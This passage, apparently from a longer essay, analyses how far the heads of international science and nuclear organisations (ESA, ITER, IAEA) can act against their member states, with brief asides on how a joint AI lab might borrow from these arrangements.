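The director-general has to persuade governments to fund the optional programmes at ESA's ministerial meetings. At the most recent meeting, in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025, Aschbacher urged ministers to spend through ESA rather than retreat to what he called "exclusively national solutions", as The Space Review reported. He asked for €22.254 billion over three years, and the ministers approved €22.070 billion, according to *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025). ESA (2025) later put the final total at €22.3 billion. The previous three-year budget was €16.9 billion.

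Aschbacher said that ESA usually receives 90 to 93% of what it requests and had never before come so close to the full amount. But the total is a poor measure of his success, because some programmes received far more than he had asked for and others far less. The following figures come from ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), which lists what each state promised to each programme.

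| Programme | Proposed (€ million) | Promised (€ million) | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and robotic exploration | 3,773 | 2,976 | 79% |
| Earth-observation research and missions (FutureEO) | 1,904 | 1,800 | 95% |
| Commercial Earth-observation products (InCubed) | 60 | 93 | 154% |
| Resilience from space, Earth observation, first phase | 100 | 167 | 167% |

States also promised about €900 million to the European Launcher Challenge, which supports new private rocket companies. According to Aschbacher, this was twice what ESA had expected. But participants completely rejected his proposal for one part of Moonlight, a lunar communications and navigation programme.

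States had agreed in advance to raise a programme's envelope by up to 20% if they promised more than it allowed. Larger surpluses, such as those of InCubed and the resilience programme, needed a further decision. The director-general therefore cannot simply move the surplus to a project that is short of money. Some promises were also provisional, because Norway still had to confirm all of its contributions after the meeting and Belgium some of its.

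#### A shortfall in exploration

The exploration programme covers Europe's part in the International Space Station, a planned lunar lander called Argonaut and missions to Mars. Aschbacher proposed a budget of €3,773 million. Twenty-four states, including Canada, which is not a member, promised €2,975.69 million, which left €797.31 million, or 21%, unfunded. Germany and Italy together provided 58% of the money promised. Britain promised €157 million, and Romania promised nothing.

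Neither Aschbacher nor a majority of the Council could make Romania pay or Britain pay more. He could cut projects, delay them or look for money later. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025) reported that he planned to revise the spending and then discuss it with the member states. Some other ESA programmes have a threshold of 80%, apparently the share that states must cover before the programme can go ahead. Exploration would have narrowly missed that threshold had it applied.

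The states had also indicated which projects they wanted to support. France divided its entire €342 million among space-station work, the Moon, Mars and two smaller items, and Italy, Spain and Britain did the same with theirs. Germany assigned only €60 million of its €885 million. Together, the contributors assigned about €2.0 billion to particular projects and left just under €1.0 billion unassigned. It is unclear how binding these preferences are, but a director-general who ignored them would have trouble at the next meeting. Aschbacher probably had most freedom with the German money, and he needed Germany's goodwill to keep that freedom.

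Germany's overall contribution rose from €3.47 billion to just over €5 billion, or 23% of the total. DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025) reported that ESA had announced in Bremen that a German astronaut would be the first European to fly around the Moon. There is no public evidence that the seat was traded for the money, but the announcement was welcome to the government paying the most.

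Aschbacher has since turned to exploration again, with a new plan for Earth orbit, the Moon and Mars. Ministers will discuss it in Rome on 15 December 2026 but will leave the main funding decisions until their 2028 meeting, according to ESA (2026). He has also described a ten-year, €10 billion effort to launch European astronauts on a European vehicle. EconoTimes' *ESA Member States to Consider Europe’s Astronaut Options in Rome* (2026) notes that the member states have not approved the money. The director-general can propose such plans, but only early preparatory work can begin, within budgets the states have already agreed.

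#### The move towards defence

The Bremen meeting also moved ESA closer to military work. Ministers approved a plan to strengthen defence cooperation, and their talks centred on the European Resilience from Space programme, SpaceDaily reported. The programme is meant to serve both security and civilian needs, for instance through more frequent satellite images. Aschbacher told ministers that space was becoming "more and more important for security and defense".

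States' support for the programme varied greatly. They pledged about €658 million to its Earth-observation part. Spain pledged half of this, nearly all of it for ESCA+, a component that no other country funded. Poland pledged €109 million, more than six times as much as Germany, which contributes far more to ESA as a whole. The first phase of the programme's first element was oversubscribed, but the second phase, for which ESA had planned €250 million, had received no contributions by the end of the meeting.

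The convention limits ESA to "exclusively peaceful purposes". The member states evidently think satellites for security and defence can fit those words, since they approved the programme without amending the treaty. Once a majority had accepted the programme, a few governments could thus take the agency into a new field by paying for it. States with doubts could decline to fund the programme, but they would still belong to the organisation that ran it.

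A similar system at a joint AI lab might let three or four members pay for a military model while the rest ignored it. If the founders wanted optional programmes without CERN's complete ban on military work, they would have to decide which subjects no group of members could fund.

### Choosing and renewing the director-general

Aschbacher, an Austrian, had directed ESA's Earth-observation programmes since 2016. He succeeded Jan Wörner of Germany after a six-month selection process. The other finalists were Pedro Duque, then Spain's science minister, and Christian Hauglie-Hanssen of Norway. Aschbacher won a confidential vote in November 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Josef Aschbacher appointed head of ESA*, and the Council formally appointed him on 17 December. The Council's chair, Anna Rathsman, defended the long process as a strict application of ESA's rules, de Selding reported in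 *ESA Council Chair defends 6-month DG selection process*.

The ESA convention does not reserve the post of director-general for any country or require it to rotate. Nationality may still matter to governments that compete for contracts, and larger contributors can find it easier to accept a candidate from a small one such as Austria. But Aschbacher's long career inside ESA is an equally good explanation for his appointment, and the vote was confidential, so nobody outside the Council can easily tell how much his nationality counted.

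Aschbacher took office on 1 March 2021, about four months before the start date SpaceNews had reported for his four-year term. In 2023 the member states extended his mandate by four years from 1 March 2025, according to WSBW's *Josef Aschbacher*. He therefore already had his second term when he presented his budget in Bremen, and no government could threaten to withhold it. The ministers could still refuse him money, and they did so for exploration.

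Aschbacher's second term runs until the end of February 2029, and no search for a successor appears to have begun by early December 2026. If the Council again allows six months for selection and some months for handover, the search will probably fall in 2028, when ministers are also due to decide the next budget. He would then be asking governments to commit billions of euros to plans that his successor would carry out.

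## ITER: a director who had to ask for authority over the project

ITER's founders divided the work of building a fusion reactor among their industries, much as ELDO's had done with a rocket. The members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the atomic energy community through which the EU takes part. Their reactor will heat hydrogen to about 150 million °C so that the nuclei fuse into helium and release energy. ITER's director-general had much broader legal powers than ELDO's secretary-general, but until 2015 those powers gave him little control over how the members made the parts. Bernard Bigot, a French research administrator, accepted the post that year on condition that he get more control.

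### The director and the Council in the ITER Agreement

The founders signed the ITER Agreement in Paris in November 2006, and the full text is in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Article 7 gives the director-general much the same general powers as ESA's convention gives its own. The director-general appoints and directs the staff, is responsible for safety, obtains the French licences and must ensure that every component is fit for use. The term lasts five years, and the Council can extend it once, by up to five more.

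Under Article 6, each member sends up to four representatives to the Council, which normally meets twice a year. Many of its most important decisions need the agreement of all seven members.

| Decision | Agreement needed |
|---|---|
| Appointing or replacing the director-general, or extending the term | All members |
| Main management structure and number of staff | All members |
| Staff regulations | All members |
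| Total budget for each phase, and how members share the cost | All members |
| Cooperation with outside organisations | All members |
| Appointing senior staff whom the director-general proposes | Consensus, or else a weighted vote |
| Annual programme and budget | Consensus, or else a weighted vote |
| Moving the manufacture of parts from one member to another | Consensus, or else a weighted vote, with the consent of the members concerned |
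| Safety and licensing | Consensus, or else a weighted vote, with the agreement of Euratom as host |

At ITER, unlike at CERN and ESA, a single member can block a director's dismissal or reappointment to a second term. It can also stop a director from reorganising senior management.

When members vote on other matters, their votes reflect their contributions, so Euratom presumably has the largest share. The agreement leaves the exact weights and majorities to the Council's rules of procedure, which the members must also adopt unanimously.

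ITER's members are bound to the project more tightly than ESA's are. No member could give notice of withdrawal in the first ten years, and Euratom can never do so. A member that leaves must still pay its share of the construction cost. But the director-general cannot go to court to make a member deliver a late part, because the agreement provides only for consultation, mediation and any other procedure the parties to a dispute accept.

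### Parts from seven separate agencies

ITER receives only about 10% of its construction resources in cash, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. The rest comes as in-kind contributions, mostly finished components. Europe provides about 45% of the total and each of the other members about 9%. The members chose this system so that their own companies would learn how to build fusion reactors. Six of them make superconducting cable for the magnets, for instance, although one or two factories would have been simpler to manage.

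Each member supplies its parts through a domestic agency, a procurement body that is legally separate from the ITER Organization in France. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy in Barcelona, answers to its own governing board and to EU institutions. For each package of work, ITER's engineers write the specifications and ITER signs an agreement with the agency. The agency then invites bids, chooses a manufacturer and pays it. The parts go to France, where the director-general's staff must check and assemble them.

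Under this system, ITER controlled the design, but the agencies paid for most of its consequences. If ITER's engineers moved a cooling pipe, for example, Fusion for Energy, which provides the buildings, would have to pay for a new opening in a wall. Before 2015, ITER had no adequate way to compensate it, so an agency in that position had good reason to resist even a sensible change.

The director-general was also trying to discipline supplier agencies whose governments supervised him through the Council. Science (2014) reported that in disputes the agencies sometimes put pressure on ITER's management through their countries' Council delegates.

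ITER, as well as the agencies, caused delays. Its engineers had not finished specifying the reactor building when construction was due to start, so Fusion for Energy agreed to begin with the data for one floor and receive the rest in stages. ITER then missed the agreed dates and kept changing the design. Fusion for Energy put some of its delays at up to 45 months. The agency had an interest in blaming ITER, but outside reviewers also found that ITER was weak at managing its design.

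### Deputies who represented their countries

The Council also appointed one deputy director-general from each member. Bigot wrote in *Nature* in 2015 that each deputy ran a large technical or administrative department and also officially represented their country. Osamu Motojima, the Japanese physicist who was director-general from 2010 to 2015, valued this second role and called the deputies "an essential communication link" with the domestic agencies (ITER Organization, *Council takes important technical and managerial decisions*, 2013).

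This arrangement was hard to reconcile with ITER's rule against outside instructions. A deputy whose department ordered parts from companies in the deputy's home country might have to choose between pressing those companies and defending them. The director-general could not easily replace such a deputy, because the Council appointed deputies.

In 2014 Motojima said he had sometimes been unable to give key posts to the best people regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, the American engineer who chaired the Council, replied that Motojima had always had that freedom but had not always been willing to resist political pressure (*Turmoil at ITER continues*, Physics Today, 2014). The agreement partly supports both men. It let Motojima refuse to propose a government's favourite, but it also required him to distribute posts among the members in relation to their contributions. A director who insisted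 on merit alone would have had to fight for each appointment in the Council.

### The Madia assessment

Article 18 requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor every two years to judge whether ITER's management is sound. The assessor has full access to staff and records, takes no instructions from any member and reports only to the Council. For the 2013 assessment the Council chose William Madia, a former director of the American national laboratories Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) lists Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former US deputy energy secretary, as his colleagues.

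By then ITER's completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and its estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion. Madia's team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". It called the leadership weak and found too many senior managers, partly because senior posts had to reflect each member's share of the funding. The official schedules had little to do with what ITER and the agencies could deliver, because governments had wanted the project to finish by a particular date. Small technical problems took far too long to solve because ITER and the agencies divided responsibility for them.

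The team also criticised the Council for often letting political considerations sway its decisions and for acting only when all the members agreed. This practice in effect gave each member a veto. The agreement does not require unanimity on most matters, so the members could have outvoted a government that was holding up an annual budget or a senior appointment.

Madia's team recommended finding a new director-general sooner than planned, removing a level of management, drawing up a realistic schedule, and strengthening systems engineering and the safety culture. It urged the Council to act like a company's board of directors. Other members might have suspected the reviewers' motives, because all three were American and some US senators wanted the country to leave ITER at the time. But an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, with little result.

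The Council responded faster this time. In November 2013 it accepted the findings and asked for a plan of action, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council takes important management and technical decisions* (2013). At the same meeting it filled two more of the national deputies' posts. On 13 February 2014, at an extraordinary session, it unanimously approved reforms that addressed every recommendation, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014). The Council also limited the report's circulation to a few senior managers and Council members, because Iotti feared that outsiders would see ITER as a failure, but the executive summary soon leaked to the *New Yorker*.

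Pressure from Washington probably helped. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funds American energy research, threatened to cancel the American contribution for 2015, which was $150 million. In the summer of 2014 her subcommittee approved a bill ordering the United States to leave ITER, though Congress later dropped the provision. Under the ten-year rule, the United States could not formally give notice until 2017, but Congress could stop paying long before that.

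Motojima said he agreed with all the recommendations, including the one to replace him. The partners had let Japan name the first director-general as consolation for losing the reactor site to Europe, and had then let it name Motojima as well. They now opened the post to other nationalities. Motojima handed over to Bigot on 5 March 2015, about three months before his term was due to end, so the members changed the director without openly dismissing him.

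### What Bigot asked for and received

Bigot had led France's atomic energy commission and had represented France in its dealings with ITER since 2008. He concluded that ITER's main problem was that no one had clear authority over the whole project. In January 2015, before the Council formally appointed him, he submitted a plan that would give the director-general this authority. He had a strong bargaining position because the members had promised reform a year earlier and needed somebody to carry it out.

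The Council accepted Bigot's plan without rewriting the treaty, which would have required every member to ratify the changes. Bigot said the Council had authorised him to make any technical decision he thought was in the project's interest. Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015) describes the main changes.

Bigot met the heads of the seven domestic agencies at least once a month on a new executive project board. If an agency head rejected one of his decisions, the dispute went to the Council, which had to settle it quickly. Similar disputes had previously lasted for months. The Council still had the final say, but an agency could no longer block a change by prolonging the discussion.

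Joint project teams of 20 to 50 people combined engineers from ITER and the agencies. The team for buildings and power supplies, which started work in July 2015, was larger, with 64 members from ITER and Fusion for Energy. The agencies kept their separate legal identities, and their staff could move temporarily to the site in France.

The reserve fund let ITER compensate an agency when a design change raised the agency's costs. Bigot thought an industrial project needed a reserve of about 20% of its manufacturing costs, but he told *Physics Today* that ITER's would be "several percent". He and Iotti said he could spend the money at his discretion. But according to Fusion for Energy, the executive project board was allocating it by the end of 2015, so the agencies had some say in how he used it.

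Bigot also obtained more freedom over senior posts. He told the Council that he would choose people for their experience and skill, regardless of nationality, and only his two deputies would need its approval.

Bigot used his new authority within months. In the summer of 2015 he blocked all further changes that affected the design of the buildings. Fusion for Energy was then able to finish the design of the reactor complex's first three levels and approve the fourth. Its schedule index, which compares completed milestones with planned ones, averaged 78% in 2015, up from 63% the year before. Bigot cannot take all the credit, because Fusion for Energy had also appointed Pietro Barabaschi as acting director in March 2015, and he introduced reforms of his own. Barabaschi, an Italian engineer, later succeeded Bigot at ITER.

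A joint AI lab that trained its models in several national computing centres could use a similar reserve of money and processor time. If the director changed a model's design and one centre had to buy new equipment, the lab could pay for the equipment from the reserve. Otherwise that centre's government would have a financial reason to oppose the change.

### One vacuum vessel, two groups of manufacturers

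Bigot's main example of ITER's problems was the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. It consists of nine wedge-shaped steel sectors, each more than 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes. The founders assigned seven sectors to Europe and two to South Korea, and each side chose its own companies.

The two sides used different manufacturing techniques and allowed different margins of error. Each had to build test pieces and prove separately that its methods worked, which added to the cost. ITER then had to join their sectors into a single ring. A change to one sector could require changes to the components around it, and each change led to another round of talks between ITER, the agencies and the manufacturers. By 2015 this had cost ITER tens of millions of euros.

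Even with his new authority, Bigot could not give all nine sectors to one manufacturer, because reversing the decision so late would have cost too much. In April 2015 the executive project board instead set up a joint team to find assembly problems before the sectors reached France. Bigot believed that taking this step earlier would have saved ITER time and money.

In 2016 South Korea took over two of Europe's vacuum vessel sectors, leaving Europe with five to make and South Korea with four, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The agreement allows such a transfer only with the consent of the members concerned, so Bigot could argue for it but not order it. Europe's last sector reached the site only in the autumn of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

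### Schedules and costs after the reforms

Bigot's reforms did not keep ITER on schedule. In 2016 the Council moved the target for first plasma, the reactor's first production of hot ionised gas, from 2018 to 2025. Three years later it unanimously gave Bigot a second term, citing the project's strong performance, according to the ITER Organization's *Steady at the helm* (2019). ITER nevertheless missed the 2025 target.

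In June 2024, Barabaschi presented a new plan that aims for fusion experiments with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 2035. These experiments are a more advanced stage than first plasma, so the delay is not simply ten years. The Council supported the plan's overall approach that November, as the ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council Meeting* (2024) reports.

Europe's expected contribution also rose, by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to an October 2025 estimate by the European Court of Auditors (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*). That is well above the €16 billion that *Science* gave for the whole project in 2014, although the two figures may use different prices and cover different periods.

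ITER's governance was not the only cause of this. IFPiLM's *ITER Council presents updated project baseline* (2024), from a Polish fusion institute, attributes the need for a new plan to the Covid-19 pandemic and the difficulty of making components nobody had made before. Some finished parts also needed repair. Slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026) show workers repairing or replacing components they could still reach, and adding new pipes where they could not reach the old ones. A director with complete control over the suppliers might have found some faults earlier, but would still have had to solve new engineering problems.

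The Council also could not give the director-general authority over France's nuclear regulator. The agreement makes ITER follow French safety and licensing law, so a director cannot speed up assembly by overruling the regulator's objections. However, the regulator recently agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which the Council expects to save time and money, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

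ITER has kept to its newest plan so far. The ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reports that its schedule and cost indices were above 1.0 for both 2024 and 2025, which means the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget. These indices measure progress against the 2024 plan, so they leave out the earlier delays.

Progress on the site is better evidence. On 28 July 2026 workers lowered the sixth of nine sector modules into the reactor pit, almost six months ahead of schedule. Each module combines a sector of the vacuum vessel with two large magnet coils and other equipment. ITER expects to install the last one in mid-2027.

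Stronger leadership may have contributed to this progress, but there are other explanations. The teams have become faster with each module they install. Alain Bécoulet, Barabaschi's deputy, also praised a group of contractors that includes China Nuclear Power Engineering. He told Xinhua, in *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026), that the Chinese side had exceeded ITER's expectations on time and cost. Xinhua is China's state news agency and had reason to publicise this, but Bécoulet was describing work that ITER supervises directly.

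Barabaschi also depends less on the domestic agencies than Bigot did in 2015, because the project has reached a later stage. All the large magnet coils of the type used in the modules had arrived by the end of 2023, and ITER's own staff and contractors put the parts together. According to Fusion for Energy's *Pietro Barabaschi appointed Director-General of ITER Organization*, he still made closer integration with the agencies a priority when he took over, seven years after Bigot had started on it.

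### The cuts of 2026

Barabaschi controlled the site, but he still depended on the members for money. In June 2026 the Council told him to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, or 20% of ITER's annual income, because it expected several members to pay less cash than planned. It ordered him to cut costs and staff without delay. ITER postponed work on about twenty systems, mostly ones whose delay would not hold up the start of research, and Barabaschi estimated that it would have to cut 6 to 8% of its posts. The ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026) gives a staff of 1,092, so the cut would affect roughly 65 to 90 people.

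These details come from Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a protest letter that the union signed with two others. ITER's public statement after the June meeting praised the project's progress but did not mention the cuts.

According to the unions, ITER told staff on 22 July that it intended to abolish their posts and gave them five working days to respond. It identified the posts only on 31 July, in the final dismissal letters. The Council had reduced the maximum compensation for losing a job from twelve months' pay to eight just before the cuts. The unions also accused Barabaschi of intimidation, because he had repeatedly mentioned possible disciplinary action in a message to staff.

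The unions represent employees of the European Commission and Fusion for Energy, not ITER's staff, and some of their information is second-hand. They had already complained in Renouveau & Démocratie's *Your visit to F4E* (2026) about a long crisis and poor staff surveys at Fusion for Energy. Still, their letter gives precise dates and cites internal documents, and its account of the dismissals is a serious criticism of how ITER treats its employees.

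The episode also shows that the director-general still has more authority over ITER's staff than over its members. Barabaschi could dismiss employees within five weeks of the Council's instruction, but he could not make the members pay what ITER had expected. A director's power over staff can even make it easier for governments to pass a funding problem on to employees.

### Barabaschi's term and succession

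Bigot died in office in May 2022, and his deputy Eisuke Tada led ITER until the Council found a successor. The members appointed Barabaschi unanimously that September, according to the ITER Organization (2022). Russia and the Western members agreed on a director only months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Barabaschi's five-year term began on 17 October 2022, so it will end in October 2027 unless the Council extends it.

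ITER does not appear to have announced an extension of Barabaschi's term or a successor by early December 2026. He may not expect to stay, since the unions reported that he had left the decision on restarting the postponed work to his successor, whom he expected to be appointed at the end of 2027. The next director would then have to deal with the effects of the staff cuts and rebuild the teams that did this work.

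Any successor will need the support of every member, including those paying less than planned. The ITER Agreement has no rule like CERN's that takes away the vote of a member in arrears.

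## IAEA: a director under the Board's control who speaks with an independent voice

The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has no project like ITER's reactor, so its director-general does not depend on member states for parts. The agency's founders put the director-general firmly under the Board of Governors. They also put the director-general in charge of the inspectors, whose findings give the office much of its influence.

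### Article VII and the missing rule on removal

The IAEA's Statute of October 1956 covers the director-general in a few lines of Article VII. The Board appoints the director for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, in which every member state has one vote. The director is the agency's "chief administrative officer" and is "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". ESA's convention describes its director-general in much stronger terms.

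The same article makes the director-general responsible for appointing and organising the staff. The IAEA's director therefore has more power over staffing than the heads of CERN and ESA, whose councils vote on senior appointments. The director must put efficiency, technical competence and integrity first, and only then consider how much each member contributes and how widely the staff represents the world's regions. The Board writes the staff regulations, so it could change them to reduce the director's freedom to choose staff.

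Unlike the conventions of CERN and ESA, Article VII has no procedure for dismissing the director-general. An IAEA Board that wanted to remove its director would probably argue that "control" includes the power to dismiss. The director's supporters could reply that the General Conference approved the appointment and must therefore approve a dismissal. The article lets the Board make rules for dismissing staff, but elsewhere it refers to "the Director General and the staff" as if they were separate, so those rules may not cover the director.

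It is also unclear how many votes a dismissal would need. Most Board decisions need a majority of the votes cast, so unless the Board set a higher threshold, a bare majority could perhaps remove a director whom two-thirds had chosen. Governments could take a dispute over the Statute's meaning to the International Court of Justice, but a ruling might come long after the director had left. This uncertainty makes dismissal legally risky for the Board but gives the director little security. There is a precedent at the chemical weapons agency, whose member states dismissed its head in 2002.

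### Who sits on the Board and how it chooses

The Board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board gives seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the leading country in any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, mostly by regional quotas, and almost none of them can stand again immediately for the same kind of seat. The countries with the largest nuclear industries therefore stay on the Board while most others rotate.

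Each Board member has one vote and no veto. The budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The Statute doesn't require a special majority for choosing a director-general, but the Board can add to the decisions that need two-thirds, and it has evidently added this one. According to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*, a profile from an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano needed a two-thirds majority in 2009. If all 35 members vote, a candidate needs 24 votes, so it takes 12 countries to block an appointment, compared with one at ITER.

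A minority of the Board can block an appointment for months, as Amano's election showed. In March 2009 the Board voted on Amano and Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, but neither won the required two-thirds majority. Amano reached it only on 2 July, and the General Conference confirmed him in September. The Board has made other appointments by acclamation, including Amano's second term and the first term of his successor, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, though an acclamation can still follow hard bargaining in private.

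The Statute does not limit the number of terms, and most directors have stayed for a long time.

| Director-general | In office | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Sterling Cole | 1957–1961 | 4 years |
| Sigvard Eklund | 1961–1981 | 20 years |
| Hans Blix | 1981–1997 | 16 years |
| Mohamed ElBaradei | 1997–2009 | 12 years |
| Yukiya Amano | 2009–2019 (died in office) | Nearly 10 years |
| Rafael Grossi | Since 2019 | 7 years so far |

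Long service gives a director knowledge and contacts that the Board's rotating members lack, but it also requires reappointment. Eklund needed the Board's approval for another term four times, Blix three times and ElBaradei twice. Each time, the voters included countries whose nuclear sites the agency inspected. A director who hopes to stay has some reason to avoid offending them.

The two-thirds rule may reduce this danger if the Board also applies it to renewals. One powerful patron cannot deliver 24 votes alone, so the director needs support from countries that disagree with one another. But the rule also makes a coordinated threat easier, because 12 countries that dislike the agency's findings could deny the director another term without agreeing on a replacement.

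### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material in the projects and agreements it covers. It also lays down what happens when they find a violation:

1. The inspectors report it to the director-general.
2. The director-general must pass the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether a violation has occurred and, if so, calls on the country to correct it.
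4. The Board informs all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. If the country does not act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and demand the return of materials.

The General Conference can also suspend the rights of a country that persistently breaks the rules, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation.

The director-general formally has no discretion in this process. Once the inspectors report a violation, the director cannot keep it from the Board, and only the Board can make the official finding. The director's influence comes mostly earlier. Inspectors return with measurements, samples and accounting records, and the director's staff judge whether a discrepancy is a clerical error, an open question or a violation.

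The Board cannot easily check their work. A governor from a small country cannot send a team to a uranium plant or analyse dust from its walls. The agency has about 2,560 employees from more than 125 countries, and its safeguards department, which carries out the inspections, had around 730 in 2010, including 245 full-time inspectors (NTI's figures). The director also reports regularly on individual countries. A sentence reporting that the agency can no longer account for a country's uranium may push the Board towards a vote, even if the director recommends nothing.

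This division of work protects both the director and the Board from an angry government. The director can say that the agency reports facts and other governments decide what they mean, while Board members can say that they merely followed the technical evidence.

#### Iran's accusations in 2025

Iran rejected that distinction in 2025. At the end of May, Grossi sent the Board a report on Iran's nuclear activities, including past work with undeclared material. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

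Iranian officials accused Grossi of writing a biased report that gave Israel a pretext to attack. They complained more sharply after he said, during the fighting, that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. They asked why he had not stressed this before the Board voted. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors knew less about its uranium than before.

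Grossi had a good defence. The Board had asked for the report, and governments on the Board drafted and passed the resolution. A country can also breach its duty to declare nuclear material without having decided to build a bomb, so both of his statements could be true. If he had softened the report because he feared how Israel might use it, he would have been making a political judgement that belongs to governments.

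Iran's criticism still points to a real power of the office. A director can report accurately and yet influence events by choosing what to emphasize and when to report it. No rule about voting majorities can remove that influence, because the Board needs somebody to tell it what the inspectors have found.

### A director campaigning for another job

Grossi's second term ends on 2 December 2027. While still running the IAEA, he is also a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general on 1 January 2027. He needs the support of at least nine of the Security Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto his candidacy. All five normally sit on the IAEA's Board too, but none can block a decision there alone.

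Article VII does not forbid a director to campaign for another post, though it requires the director and staff to avoid any action that "might reflect on their position as officials". A strict reader could apply this to a campaign that depends on governments whose nuclear activities the agency inspects. But reading the rule to bar serving officials from seeking promotion would exclude many of the UN's most experienced candidates. The current favourite, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, also heads a UN body, although hers deals with trade and has no inspection role.

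The Security Council tests support for candidates in straw polls, which are informal secret ballots whose results usually leak. After the sixth, on 16 October 2026, none of the seven candidates had the backing of all five permanent members, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). Grossi then seemed to be in a fairly strong position. On 5 November he received nine votes in favour and four against, with two members expressing no opinion, according to Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026). He was second to Grynspan, and still second on 20 November, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 9th straw poll for next secretary-general* (2026).

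His support had fallen by the tenth poll, on 30 November. Eight members opposed him, including three of the permanent five, and the other two supported him, according to the Argentine news site Diario Panorama's *Rafael Grossi sigue en carrera por la ONU*. He therefore had at most seven votes in favour, too few to win even without a veto.

Grossi was still a candidate in early December, and nobody had won. Grynspan led the tenth poll by 11 votes to 4, but two permanent members opposed her (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026) described the whole field as having the same difficulty with the permanent members as Grossi.

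A campaign of this kind could affect how a director does the job. Diario Panorama reported that Grossi appeared to have the Trump administration's support and that Russia had publicly criticised his conduct during the war in Ukraine. A report that pleased Washington might lose him Moscow's vote, and one that pleased Moscow might lose him Washington's. A director might favour one power, but might equally become cautious with all five. Excessive caution would be hard for the Board to detect, because it would appear only as milder wording or a later report.

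### The Russian deputy

In November 2026 Grossi appointed a head of the IAEA's Department of Nuclear Energy, who ranks as a deputy director-general, and the choice brought his independence into question. Mikhail Chudakov, the department's head since 2015, had previously held senior positions at Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The agency suspended him in September after an ethics investigation into a book he had published under a pseudonym that contained derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities.

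On 16 November Grossi sent all 35 Board members a note proposing another Russian, Alexey Ferapontov, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026), an Associated Press story. The note, which the Associated Press had seen, also named an American to head the management department and a candidate from North Macedonia for a director's post in the safeguards department. Grossi offered the Board an informal briefing but did not need its approval.

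Ferapontov is deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since March 2022, and Rostekhnadzor has issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's six reactors. Ukraine imposed sanctions on Ferapontov in February 2023 for his part in Russia's attempt to make the seizure look lawful. He visited the plant in April 2024, according to a Greenpeace letter urging Grossi not to appoint him.

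Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the choice "categorically unacceptable". He also mentioned Grossi's UN campaign and warned against letting political considerations influence such decisions. Grossi confirmed his plan the same day, 18 November, at a press conference during the Board's regular meeting. He described Ferapontov as a well-known expert in nuclear safety and security and said he appointed individuals, not countries.

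Criticism continued after the meeting, according to *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026), an account from Bellona, an environmental organisation that has long criticised Rosatom. On 21 November a Russian diplomat in Vienna said that Grossi had approved the appointment and that Ferapontov would arrive in early 2027. Three days later Ukraine's foreign and energy ministries demanded that Grossi reverse it, because they considered it incompatible with the Statute's requirements of integrity and independence. The EU said it regretted the decision. Grossi stood by the appointment in a BBC interview, saying he was "not appointing a policy or rewarding a country" and pointing out that a Russian had held the post before.

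#### The case for and against the appointment

Grossi can find some support in the Statute, under which he must consider members' contributions and recruit widely. Replacing one Russian official with another also keeps the existing balance. An American, Margaret Doane, had earlier headed the management department, so the note as a whole looks like the usual distribution of senior posts among large members. Ferapontov has worked in nuclear regulation since 2003. His department advises countries on nuclear power and fuel. Other departments handle inspections and nuclear safety, so he would not supervise the inspectors.

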